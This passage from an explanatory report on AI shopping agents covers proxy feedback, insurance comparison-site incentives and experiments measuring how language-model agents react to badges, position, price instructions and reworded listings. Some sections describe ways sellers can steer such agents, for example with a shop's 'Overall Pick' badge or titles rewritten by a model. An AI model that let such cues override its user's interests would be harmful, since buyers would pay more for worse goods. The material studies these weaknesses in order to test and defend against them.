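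Defaqto, a ratings agency, had also told the CMA that more policies were earning four or five stars. Fairer Finance replied that insurers can earn points by adding unnecessary features while cutting benefits that matter more. If so, the quality rating had become another proxy for sellers to exploit. A shopping agent that counts features would have the same weakness.

The argument revived after Which? filed a super-complaint, a formal complaint the regulator must answer, about home and travel insurance in September 2025. The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee then opened an inquiry. At a June hearing, transcribed in *The regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026), James Daley of Fairer Finance said that an insurer has to be among the top five brands on a comparison site to sell a policy there, so insurers had cut cover and raised excesses and administration charges.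 He described cheap "essentials" car policies that leave out cover for windscreens, keys or a courtesy car; the omissions vary by insurer. Windscreens now cost more to repair because many contain electronics.

Insurers can remove some cover without hollowing out a policy. Many home policies once included bicycles, and people without one can now pay less. Fairer Finance accepts this unbundling but objects to new exclusions and excesses in core cover, which buyers may not notice. The comparison sites' trade body also defends cheaper policies, arguing that people on tight budgets often deliberately accept less cover for a lower price. An agent could judge whether a policy is hollowed out for a particular user by asking whether they would knowingly give up the missing cover for the saving.

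The cause is also disputed. In its *Written Evidence (CIM0037)*, from July 2026, the Digital Comparison Association acknowledges "tiered and hollowed out products" in several kinds of insurance. It blames the spread of tiers on a 2022 rule that stopped insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Daley agrees that the rule encouraged insurers to sell several versions of a policy, but says price competition on comparison sites is also to blame.

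The pattern across products gives only weak support to the idea that price ranking is the main cause of bad claims outcomes. The association says that comparison sites bring in 55% to 60% of new car-insurance premiums, but only about 27% of home-insurance purchases and 26% of travel-insurance purchases. If price ranking were the main cause, car insurance should have the worst outcomes. But insurers accept 99% of car claims and 63% of buildings claims, according to figures that Which? gave the committee. Daley calls the 99% misleading, because some insurers leave out customers who phone and learn that their policy does not cover the loss. Car insurance is also a simpler product, which could hide an effect of the ranking.

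Whatever the cause, buyers lack information about quality. The FCA found that 79% of claimants were satisfied with how the insurer handled their claim, but three in ten consumers said they had too little information to judge the quality of policies, according to Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown*. *Lords Committee demands FCA goes further and faster on home, travel insurance* (Simms, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Lords committee urged the FCA to go "further and faster" in enforcing its rules.

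*ABI rejects peer's call for minimum policy standards on comparison websites* (Thomas, 2026) reports that one member of the committee had proposed minimum standards for policies on comparison sites, and that the insurers' trade body rejected the proposal. The FCA's David Geale warned that standardising terms too far could itself reduce what policies cover (Insurance Times, 2026). A shopping agent's hard constraints carry a similar risk. If many agents accept any warranty of at least twelve months and give no credit for a longer one, a maker that offers three years has a reason to cut it to one year.

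### When sellers have most reason to respond

Sellers gain most from adapting to a ranking when it controls a large share of their sales. Pricewatch's retailers depended on one list. AI assistants still bring retailers very little traffic, so few sellers have as much reason to redesign a product for them, though that could change sooner in some product categories than in others. Sellers would also have more reason to adapt to an agent that always buys the top offer, because lower-ranked sellers would get no sales from it. On Pricewatch, fewer than a third of buyers chose the lowest-priced firm.

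How sellers respond also depends on how easily someone can verify what they changed. Pricewatch largely solved the problem of shipping fees, because a fee is a number it could require from shops and add to the price. It had no similar remedy for unreliable modules. Many shops gave almost no technical details, and a buyer might discover a fault only after installing the module. Insurance is also hard to verify, because most buyers never make the claim that would test the policy.

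Prices and terms change faster than products. In an average hour, three of the 24 retailers on the first two pages of a Pricewatch list changed their prices. A seller can add a restocking fee or rewrite a description to appeal to AI buyers just as quickly, but a power-bank maker needs time to redesign its product. A designer should therefore expect fees and terms to change first, and check for those changes soon after launch.

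A designer can check how sellers respond by recording a few attributes that the agent does not score, such as the warranty, return period and restocking fee, for its highest-ranked offers and a sample of lower-ranked ones. If terms are worse at the top, the ranking is probably rewarding sellers for worsening them. This comparison would not reveal a decline across the whole market, as in the insurance dispute, so the record has to begin before launch. Even then, rising costs rather than the ranking could explain the decline. The designer should also compare the listed price with the amount the seller finally charges.

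### What an agent can do that a sorted list cannot

Ellison and Ellison explain that the cheap module worked as bait because buyers could not ask Pricewatch to find a "decent-quality memory module sold with reasonable shipping, return, warranty, and other terms". A shopping agent built on a language model can take that request, read the terms of fifty shops, reject those with a restocking fee, and rank the rest by the price of the module the user will actually buy.

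In the add-on model, upgrade prices rise to the monopoly level if shoppers learn them one shop at a time and visiting a second shop takes any effort at all. Making search faster is therefore not enough to bring those prices down. If an agent instead collects every shop's upgrade price before choosing a shop, shops have to compete on the better module too.

When software reads prices from shops' own pages, merchants can cause it to get those prices wrong. Pricewatch mostly avoided this problem by having sellers enter their prices in its database, but Yahoo's shopping search gathered prices from merchants' pages. When Ellison and Ellison searched it for a memory module in 2001, the five cheapest results came from merchants who had got the software to read their price as zero. A person could easily see the real prices, which were 50% to 100% higher than Pricewatch's. The next hundred or so results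 were also misread prices or items in the wrong category. Language models interpret pages far better than that software did, but an agent should still confirm an unusually low price at checkout before ranking the offer.

Sellers can use better technology as well. Ellison and Ellison's supplement sketches a model in which the difficulty of searching equals a starting level, minus the effect of the search engine's investment, plus the effect of the sellers' investment. Better technology can therefore make searching easier or harder, depending on whether it helps the search engine or the sellers more. For example, a language model can make return policies easier to read, but sellers can also use it to write complicated ones more easily.

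Reviews can supply facts that the terms leave out, such as whether a module failed in its first month or a shop refused a refund. They help less with insurance. Daley told the committee that most insurers have high ratings on the review site Trustpilot because most reviewers have never made a claim and wrote their review minutes after buying. An agent could give more weight to reviews that describe a claim, although there will be fewer of these.

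Other information is unavailable to any agent. The Digital Comparison Association says insurers do not release enough data for its members to compare how well insurers pay claims. It also says insurers produce policy documents at the end of the purchase, so an agent may not see the exact wording when it ranks offers. If an agent cannot find out how an insurer handles claims, it should tell the user so instead of treating all insurers as equal.

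The association also warns that AI tools outside British regulation may give inaccurate answers, omit much of the market and leave buyers without access to the financial ombudsman. Its members compete with these tools, but a designer can check before launch whether buyers would have access to the ombudsman. A user who can't get an independent ruling on a rejected claim could lose more money than they saved on the premium.

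Comparison sites could ask buyers more about what they need, but Daley says they avoid this because some customers would leave before buying and the site would lose its commission. An agent that already knows where its user lives and what they own could skip many of those questions. But if its developer earns a commission on each sale, the developer has the same reason to leave out the rest.

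## Choosing the feedback that corrects the agent: evidence from recommender systems

A developer can correct some of a shopping agent's mistakes by learning from what users do after it suggests or buys something. But all feedback is only a proxy for what users value, so an agent trained to get more clicks or sales can drift from what they want, just as one that looks for the lowest price can.

Online shops commonly use six signals:

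| Signal | What it captures | When it arrives | How optimising it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Interest in a listing | Within seconds | The agent favours offers that attract attention |
| Purchases | Willingness to pay for what the listing promises | Minutes to days | It favours sellers who promise too much |
| Star ratings | Early impressions of the buyers who leave a review | Days to weeks | It favours products that impress at first, and fake reviews |
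| Returns | Problems serious enough to justify sending the product back | Days to weeks, until the return period ends | It favours sellers who make returns difficult |
| Repeat purchases | Whether buyers come back | Months or years | It favours goods that run out or break |
| Stated satisfaction | The user's own judgement | Whenever the developer asks | It favours whatever pleases people at the moment they answer |

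The $17 charger that failed after five weeks could have looked like a success on most of these. Its owner paid for it, might have given it five stars on the first day, and could not return it after fourteen days. A replacement bought from the same shop would even have counted as a repeat purchase. Asking the owner about satisfaction would have revealed the fault only after the charger failed.

Purchases also depend on which offer a shop features, such as the one Amazon puts in its BuyBox. A developer who treats every sale as evidence of the user's preferences will partly learn what the shop wants to sell.

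### Booking.com's 150 models

The travel site Booking.com has published evidence on whether improving a proxy improves the result a business wants. At a conference in 2019, its researchers Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez described the company's experience with about 150 machine-learning models. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of their paper, explains that the company judges models by randomised trials, which measure business results such as the conversion rate (the share of visitors who book).

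The researchers compared each of 23 models that classify or rank things with a newer version. They measured how much better the newer version predicted past data and how much it changed the business result in a trial. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of about −0.1 between the two, so a better score on past data was almost useless for predicting whether the new version would do better with customers.

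With so few comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.3. Earlier trials had also already shown that the older versions were valuable, which left less room for improvement. Despite this result, every type of model the company used had brought it some business value.

Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations, only one of which is a case of Goodhart's law. Another is that there may have been no more value to gain. A third is that the old and new versions may have agreed too often for a trial to detect a difference. Motohashi (2019), in slides also titled *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that is right 80% of the time. If a new version corrects half of the errors but makes new ones in another 5% of cases, only about 15% of users see anything different. The fourth explanation is that some customers may have found very accurate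 predictions unsettling.

The remaining explanation is that a model can raise its proxy without helping the customer. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a person was viewing. People clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, but so many choices overwhelmed people and fewer booked. A shopping agent trained on clicks could have the same effect by showing twelve nearly identical 65-watt chargers. We can't tell from the correlation how often this happened at Booking.com, because the other three explanations would also weaken it.

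Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes a similar pattern. A team makes changes that increase likes by 20%, and the experiment looks like a success. Long-term data later shows that the outcome the team cared about has barely moved. Likes are informative when people give them spontaneously because they enjoyed a song, but a more prominent like button would produce more likes without improving the music.

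Booking.com got some of its largest improvements by changing what a model learned from. In one case, it began inferring preferences from the text of guest reviews instead of from clicks. Some outcomes, however, are unknown for months. For example, a model can predict at booking whether a guest will write a review, but nobody can check the prediction until after the stay.

Large retailers, too, can test only a small number of rankings in live experiments, so they use measures on past data to choose which ones to try, as Wang, Gao and colleagues explain in *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*. A poor measure can eliminate a good ranking before any customer sees it.

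### What people click on and what they say they want

Developers can check what clicks seem to show by asking users what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying, sharing or lingering for two minutes. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, shuffled together at random, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

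Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. In Twitter's own experiments, this kind of ranking had made people spend more time on the site, so a developer who looked only at time spent would have considered it a success for political tweets too.

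The small average preference for the ranking hid a different result for politics. Developers of shopping agents should therefore compare clicks with stated preferences separately for each type of product, since the two may agree for printer paper but not for clothes in a countdown sale.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the top ten included fewer tweets by political opponents. Hostility towards the person's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So stated preferences may accurately describe what each person wants to read, but they are also an imperfect guide for reducing hostility in general.

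This second result is less certain, because about half of the tweets available for re-ranking had already been selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the study covers a single point in time.

Engagement is still useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review based on a workshop of experts from companies and universities, finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases user retention. Adding quality measures or surveys about individual items increases retention further. Milli co-wrote the review, so the two works are not fully independent.

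The review also finds that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure. A developer who sees no change in satisfaction therefore can't conclude that a new ranking does no harm. Few people use controls that let them adjust a ranking, but the choices they make with them agree well with surveys and measures of quality. In a shopping agent, a "never buy from this seller again" button might likewise give a small amount of good evidence.

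### Why choices can misreport what people want

A company can misread its users even if it cares only about their welfare. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills the bowl after a guest eats all the potato chips. The guest may have wanted to stop and hoped the host would take the bowl away. Refilling it would probably have been right if it had held salad, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by looking at the empty bowl.

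In their model, a person looks at one item after another and makes decisions in two ways. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its judgement as what the person really wants. Each item has a probability p of tempting system 1, in which case the person moves on to the next item automatically. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 would still get something out of another. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of what the person could have done instead. This gives

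expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the person wanted to see, and the second covers those they saw after they would have preferred to stop. If the expected net value is negative, system 2 decides not to visit.

Suppose a shopping agent offers its user a feed of deals, with v = 1.3 and W = 1. The developer tries to make the user look at more of them:

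| Feed | p | q | Deals viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 0 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |

The last two feeds get the same number of views, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is better than the original. A developer who counts only views can't distinguish them.

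If the developer makes the feed more tempting than the third row, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation changes, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. Views rise with temptation for as long as the user visits, so the developer would see engagement improve steadily, peak just before the user gives up, and then suddenly disappear.

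More temptation can benefit users, because tempting deals may also be better. If v = 1.3 + 0.4p, net value rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.87, although the number of deals viewed keeps growing, from 10 to more than 16. This is harmful drift, with the same rise and fall as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute recommendation model.

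The model assumes that system 2 is right about what the person wants, and someone who enjoys browsing deals might reasonably disagree. The model also describes a stream of similar items, which fits a feed better than a single request for a charger. An agent that handles such a request could protect its user from temptation by leaving out the feed. But an agent that learns from past purchases also learns from impulse purchases, and may reorder late-night snacks that its user was trying to give up.

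In the model, system 2 always decides whether to visit, so a return visit is better evidence that the user values the service than a long visit is. It is still weak evidence, because it shows only that the user expects some benefit. A developer may also have to wait months to see whether users return.

### Faster delivery promises, more sales and more returns

Sales can also rise because customers believe a promise. In *Sooner or Later?*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when Collage.com, which prints customers' photos on mugs and other products, changed its delivery estimates without changing the deliveries. The data cover 212,340 transactions in 7,090 US cities.

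Collage.com had given all customers the same delivery estimate, although some lived much closer to its suppliers than others. Halfway through a six-month study that began in September 2016, it started to adjust the estimate by location. The estimated delivery time became shorter in 13.5% of cities, became longer in 58.5% and stayed the same in the rest, according to Emory Business' *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* (2020). This let the researchers compare how buying changed in each group. One of the researchers, Joseph Golden, was the company's chief executive.

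Promising delivery one day faster raised sales by 0.73%, profits by 2.0% and the value of each order by 3.5%. It also led to more returns and made customers less likely to come back. The satisfaction score showed no effect from the faster promise. A developer who checked only sales and satisfaction would have concluded that promising faster delivery was good for everyone.

The survey may have missed the problem because few customers answered it. Cui and colleagues had return records for 175,647 transactions in one analysis but satisfaction scores for only 13,719, about one in thirteen. Late deliveries were also rare, at 1.8% of orders under the company's usual promise. They estimate that 13.7% would have been late if the company had promised delivery three days sooner.

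They then calculated which promise would earn the company most in the long run. This depends on a parameter for the long-term value of keeping a customer. When it is 7, promising faster delivery can raise the total expected profit from a customer by more than 5%. At 20, the best promise is one day faster and the gain is only 0.33%. Above 22, the company earns most by keeping its current promise. So a seller can profit from promising too much, even after accounting for the customers it loses.

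A developer has the same incentive if it tunes a shopping agent to maximise its own long-term revenue. If a birthday present arrives late but the user keeps using the agent, the developer's revenue won't reflect the harm to the user.

Return rates are also an imperfect measure of product quality. IESE Business School reports that they are lower when an order arrives in one package instead of several, and suggests that waiting for the rest of an order can make people dissatisfied with the products themselves. A high return rate may therefore reflect how a seller ships its goods more than how good they are, while restocking fees like those on Pricewatch may keep the rate low by discouraging people from returning bad products.

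### Rejected and regretted AI recommendations

*Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports on a 2026 SmartCustomer survey in which some consumers regretted following AI's advice on purchases. Most thought AI companies bear at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind their recommendations. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) describes research that found consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest.

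A high rejection rate is less worrying than it sounds, because someone who needs one charger and is shown three has to reject at least two of them, or 67%. Rejections are more informative if the agent asks for a reason, since "too expensive" and "wrong plug" call for different corrections. But people can only reject a product for faults they can see before buying it, so many would have accepted the $17 charger.

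Regret can reveal faults that appear later, which makes it a better signal of durability. But people also regret some of the purchases they choose themselves. To learn whether an agent does better or worse, a developer could ask users whether they regret similar products bought with and without it. Users who delegate a purchase may differ from those who don't, so the fairest test would assign people to the agent at random.

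### Simulated customers who approve of their own choices

Real feedback is slow, so some developers may want to have a language model play the customer. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Forty people each used Rufus for two tasks, such as finding a monitor for $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers collected information about each person's background, shopping habits and personality. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older AI model, play each person and repeat the tasks.

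These simulated customers chose the same product as the person they represented in only 1.3% of cases, yet they rated their satisfaction with their own choices at 3.97 out of 5 on average. The real participants rated theirs at 4.5, so the simulations were not unusually easy to please. A developer who saw only the simulations' satisfaction score could not have told that they were choosing different products from the people they represented.

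A simulated customer's choice can differ from the person's without being worse. In one pair, the person picked an LG monitor and the simulated customer picked an MSI monitor, both with 4K resolution. The real participants only added products to a basket and rated them straight away, so their 4.5 rating doesn't measure how satisfied they would have been after using the products.

The simulated customers' comments may be more misleading than their scores. Some human participants were frustrated when Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them unsuitable clothes, or when it offered less choice than an ordinary search. The simulated customers rarely reported frustration and mostly praised Rufus as efficient and well organised. Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated feedback as a rough guide early in development, alongside feedback from people. It could help a developer find a broken checkout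 page, but it is poor evidence of what a particular user likes.

### Combining early and late feedback

Late feedback is usually better, but a developer can't wait months before making any correction. There is also less of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 5% to 6%, a trial needs about 8,000 purchases in each of two groups. Early signals can fill the gap if the developer relies on them less as later results arrive. For a measure such as the share of a seller's chargers that fail within 90 days, a simple rule is

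estimate = (k × early prediction + n × observed rate) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of purchases whose outcome is known, and k is the number of such purchases that would be as informative as the early prediction. If p is the predicted rate and d is the typical error of earlier predictions, k is approximately p(1 − p)/d².

Suppose clicks, sales and first reviews predict that 5% of a seller's chargers will fail, but 12% of those old enough to check have failed. k is about 53 if earlier predictions were typically wrong by 3 percentage points, and about 5 if they were typically wrong by 10.

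| Purchases with a known outcome | Estimate if past errors were 3 points | Estimate if past errors were 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 11.4% |
| 500 | 11.3% | 11.9% |

The developer should keep recalculating d from recent purchases that the agent itself selected. Once an agent ranks sellers by early reviews, it will tend to choose those whose reviews are too favourable, and some sellers will start buying reviews. As the errors grow, k falls and the agent gives early reviews less weight.

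The later outcome has to matter to the user, so the agent should ask after 90 days whether the product still works and whether the user would buy it again. It should ask a random sample of buyers and follow up with those who don't reply, because people with a complaint may be more likely to answer.

Changes to the agent itself need a similar delay. A developer can use clicks and sales to decide which changes are worth trying, then keep a random group of users on the old version until the later results arrive. Before the trial starts, the developer should set the largest acceptable increase in failures or regret, and reject the change if the increase exceeds that limit, however much sales have grown. Collage.com's promise of faster delivery would have passed the first stage easily, but could have been rejected at the second because returns rose and the company lost customers.

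This method can't replace safety rules. If one charger in 2,000 starts a fire, there is a 78% chance that none of 500 purchased chargers will. Fire safety therefore has to remain a hard constraint, even for a seller whose customers have all been satisfied so far.

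## Testing what the agent responds to

A developer can learn from feedback how purchases turned out, but not why the agent made them. The developer may have told a language-model agent to weigh price against delivery time, but its choices may depend mostly on which offer comes first. The developer can find this out by putting the agent in a mock shop, changing the offers at random and recording how its choices change.

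Asking an agent for its preferences is less reliable than observing its choices. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) ranked twelve language models' preferences among news outlets, research journals and online shops, first by asking the models directly, then by having them choose between items with the same content but different source names. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and types of source. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to larger followings when choosing between articles.

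### Recovering weights from choices

In a real shop, a popular product often has a high rating, a badge and a place near the top of the page, so sales alone can't show which of these attracted the agent. Researchers can test each one separately in a mock shop. ACES, the mock shop built for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, has eight categories: fitness watches, phone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. Each category has eight listings taken from Amazon, shown to the agent in two rows of four. The agent can't open any further pages and has to pick one listing.

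The researchers made 500 versions of each category. They shuffled the listings and randomly changed every price, rating and number of reviews. They also moved three badges between listings: "Sponsored", a low-stock warning, and "Overall Pick", which is the shop's own endorsement.

They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choices between several options. It gives each offer a score:

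V = β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(number of reviews) + badge effects + position effects + θ

θ stands for everything about a product that stays the same between versions, such as its brand. A badge or position effect counts only if the offer has that badge or position. The probability that the agent chooses offer j is

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + … + exp(V₈)]

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the agent's actual choices most probable. V describes only what the agent tends to choose, so a high V doesn't imply a high true value.

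For GPT-4.1, the rating coefficient is 8.3. An extra 0.1 stars therefore adds 0.83 to an offer's score and multiplies the odds that the agent picks it by e^0.83, or about 2.3. This would raise a 10% chance of being picked to about 20%.

All of a model's coefficients shrink if its choices are more random, so comparing a single coefficient between models can mislead. Dividing by the model's price coefficient, β₁, removes this effect. A change that adds Δ to the score offsets multiplying the price by exp(−Δ/β₁). For GPT-4.1, β₁ is −1.61 and an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 to the score, which offsets multiplying the price by exp(0.83/1.61), or 1.67. Other things equal, the agent is as likely to choose a $33 charger with 4.6 stars as a $20 charger with 4.5. A designer can ask users whether they would accept that trade, and most would probably refuse.

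The logit is a weighted sum, so it can't represent a hard constraint. Designers should test constraints separately, using offers just inside and just outside the limit. In ACES, six of the seven models stayed within a stated budget in every trial, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 exceeded it in 4% of trials.

### What moved the 2025 models

The detailed results cover three models from 2025, which had no instructions except to choose a good product for a typical person. The table gives the price change that would offset each change to a listing:

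| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| 0.1 more stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are rough because the researchers kept about 95% of prices between 0.56 and 1.8 times the original, so a price rise of 90% or more lies outside most of their data. The effects on choice are more certain. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance of selection to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

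The researchers assigned the badge at random, so it carried no information about the products in this experiment. On a real marketplace it might reflect good sales or few returns, so giving it some weight is reasonable. But if an agent treats the badge as worth nearly the whole price of the product, the shop can largely decide what the agent buys by choosing which products get the badge.

In a shuffled list, a product's position is no reason to choose it. Yet if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third and fourth. The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of data, so it doesn't come only from how the models read images.

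Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on real shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did and were less likely to skip a listing because it ranked low. But they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the ranking. An agent can therefore miss a good offer without comparing it with the others, which undermines the main argument for letting software do the search.

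### Small discounts and small differences in rating

In a simpler test, ACES showed the models eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. An agent that chose at random would miss the better offer 87.5% of the time. The models missed it this often:

| Model | 1% discount | 10% discount | 0.1 more stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
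| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models generally did better, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to pick the better-rated product 6.7% of the time, far less often than its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.

Missing a 1% discount on a $20 charger costs the user only 20 cents. But the error shows that a language model may not carry out even a simple comparison exactly, while ordinary code can sort eight prices without such mistakes.

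The logit with GPT-4.1's coefficient predicts that GPT-4.1 would choose an offer rated 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones about 25% of the time, but in this test it did so 85% of the time. The logit applies the same randomness to choices whether products are identical or differ in brand, size and material. The exchange rates therefore describe how an agent chooses between unlike products. A designer whose agent chooses among forty sellers of the same charger should use the simpler test.

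### Asking for a low price

The ACES researchers next told the models to ignore position, which made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Then they added one more sentence, saying that the user was price sensitive. This changed the choices a great deal. For GPT-4.1, the coefficients imply these exchange rates:

| Change to the listing | Price rise it offsets, original instructions | Price rise it offsets, price-sensitive user |
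|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 97% | 7% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 64% | 1% |
| 0.1 more stars | 64% | 5% |

The coefficients still show position effects, as the researchers point out, but these effects are fairly small when expressed in money. The badge loses almost all of its influence.

The instruction also removes most of the weight on ratings, one of the few signs of quality in these listings. The agent would have paid $33 instead of $20 for an extra 0.1 stars, but now it will pay only about $21. Many users who mention price probably want a trade-off between these two, so an instruction meant to save them money can increase drift from what they value.

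The instruction also affects sellers. When a product has a small market share, its price coefficient roughly equals its price elasticity of demand. Without the instruction, the coefficient was between −1.6 and −2.2 for the three models, close to estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands. When the instruction described a price-sensitive user, it was between −5.6 and −9.2. Demand was even more sensitive to price for Pricewatch's memory modules, which were much more alike. How users or developers phrase the request therefore partly determines how strongly agents reward sellers for low prices, and for the obfuscation that comes with them.

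### Asking for speed, and Amazon's own choice

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of delivery time, which ACES does not vary. They used real offers that Abhisek Dash and colleagues had collected for an earlier study of Amazon. The models chose between several sellers of the same product, who differed in price, delivery time, rating, number of reviews and whether Amazon handled the shipping. The models received either no guidance or an instruction to focus on price or on delivery time.

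With no guidance, GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, tended to choose sellers with high ratings. It chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time, and 70% when told to focus on price. It chose the fastest seller 53.9% of the time, and 69.3% when told to focus on delivery time. The focus on speed also made the model give less weight to price, as the price instruction in ACES had taken weight from another attribute. A user who asks for a charger "quickly" may not expect the agent to pay less attention to price.

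These percentages don't measure how much weight a model gives to each attribute. In real offers, the fastest seller may also be the cheapest or have the best rating, and a model that considers only ratings would then appear to favour speed. Choosing a more expensive seller isn't always an error either, since an instruction to focus on price doesn't mean that nothing else matters. To find out how much more an agent will pay to get an item a day sooner, a designer would have to vary price and delivery time independently, as ACES did with price and rating.

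The comparison with Amazon is easier to interpret. Amazon's BuyBox algorithm, which picks the default seller for each product, strongly favoured offers that Amazon sold or shipped. The language models gave more weight to price and ratings, even without guidance, so they often chose a different seller. Khan and colleagues note that Dash and colleagues had found a similar divergence when people chose between sellers. These findings suggest that an agent can protect its user from a shop's preference for its own services, provided the agent compares all the sellers instead of accepting the default.

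In a separate task, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this did little to reduce the bias. ACES found the same for instructions to ignore position. In both studies, models responded better to instructions about what the user wanted than to instructions about what to ignore. Removing an irrelevant cue from the data is therefore safer than telling the agent to disregard it.

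### Rewritten listings and updated models

A seller can sometimes win more of an agent's purchases without changing the product. In ACES, the researchers recorded each shopping model's choices over 200 runs, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category. GPT-4.1 could see rivals' sales but was told not to invent features. The researchers then repeated the 200 runs with the new title.

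The product with the reworded listing gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover. Most of the gains came from six of the 24 combinations of category and model, and the changes in the other 18 were not statistically significant. Chance alone would probably produce about one significant result in 24, so six is good evidence that wording matters, although a seller can't count on a gain.

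Rewording a product's title without changing its facts should not change an agent's choice, even though a clearer title may help the agent notice a feature the user needs. Designers can test this by paraphrasing listings at random, keeping the facts the same, and counting how often the agent's choice changes.

An update to the model can alter purchases just as much. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the full release, several products in ACES lost or gained large shares of sales, and one washing machine lost 25.6 percentage points. The model's slight bias toward the bottom row also became a clear bias toward the top row. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave very similar results in early August and late September 2025. Designers therefore have the most reason to repeat the tests when the underlying model changes.

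The main effects persist in newer models. A poster for the revised *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, reports that position effects still differ between models, that "Sponsored" badges reduce selection and that the shop's endorsement raises it significantly. The revised paper's abstract puts more emphasis on market concentration. It reports that agents often favour a few products and ignore others entirely, but that these preferences are unstable. These models have newer successors too, so the exchange rates for 2025 models are useful mainly as examples of what to measure.

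Tests with another system, ABxLab, support the general result. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop. The agents' choices shifted substantially and in predictable directions. Cherep and colleagues stress that this happened even though software doesn't have the cognitive limits that shape human biases, so an agent that can read every listing may still respond to the same cues as a hurried shopper.

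### Pricing a seller's cue in money

How often an agent chooses a product with a cue, such as a claim that it is popular, can be a poor measure of the cue's strength. If two products are otherwise identical, even a weak cue may win every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the extra price the cue's price-equivalent:

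price-equivalent = the smallest premium at which the agent chooses the product with the cue in at most 50% of trials

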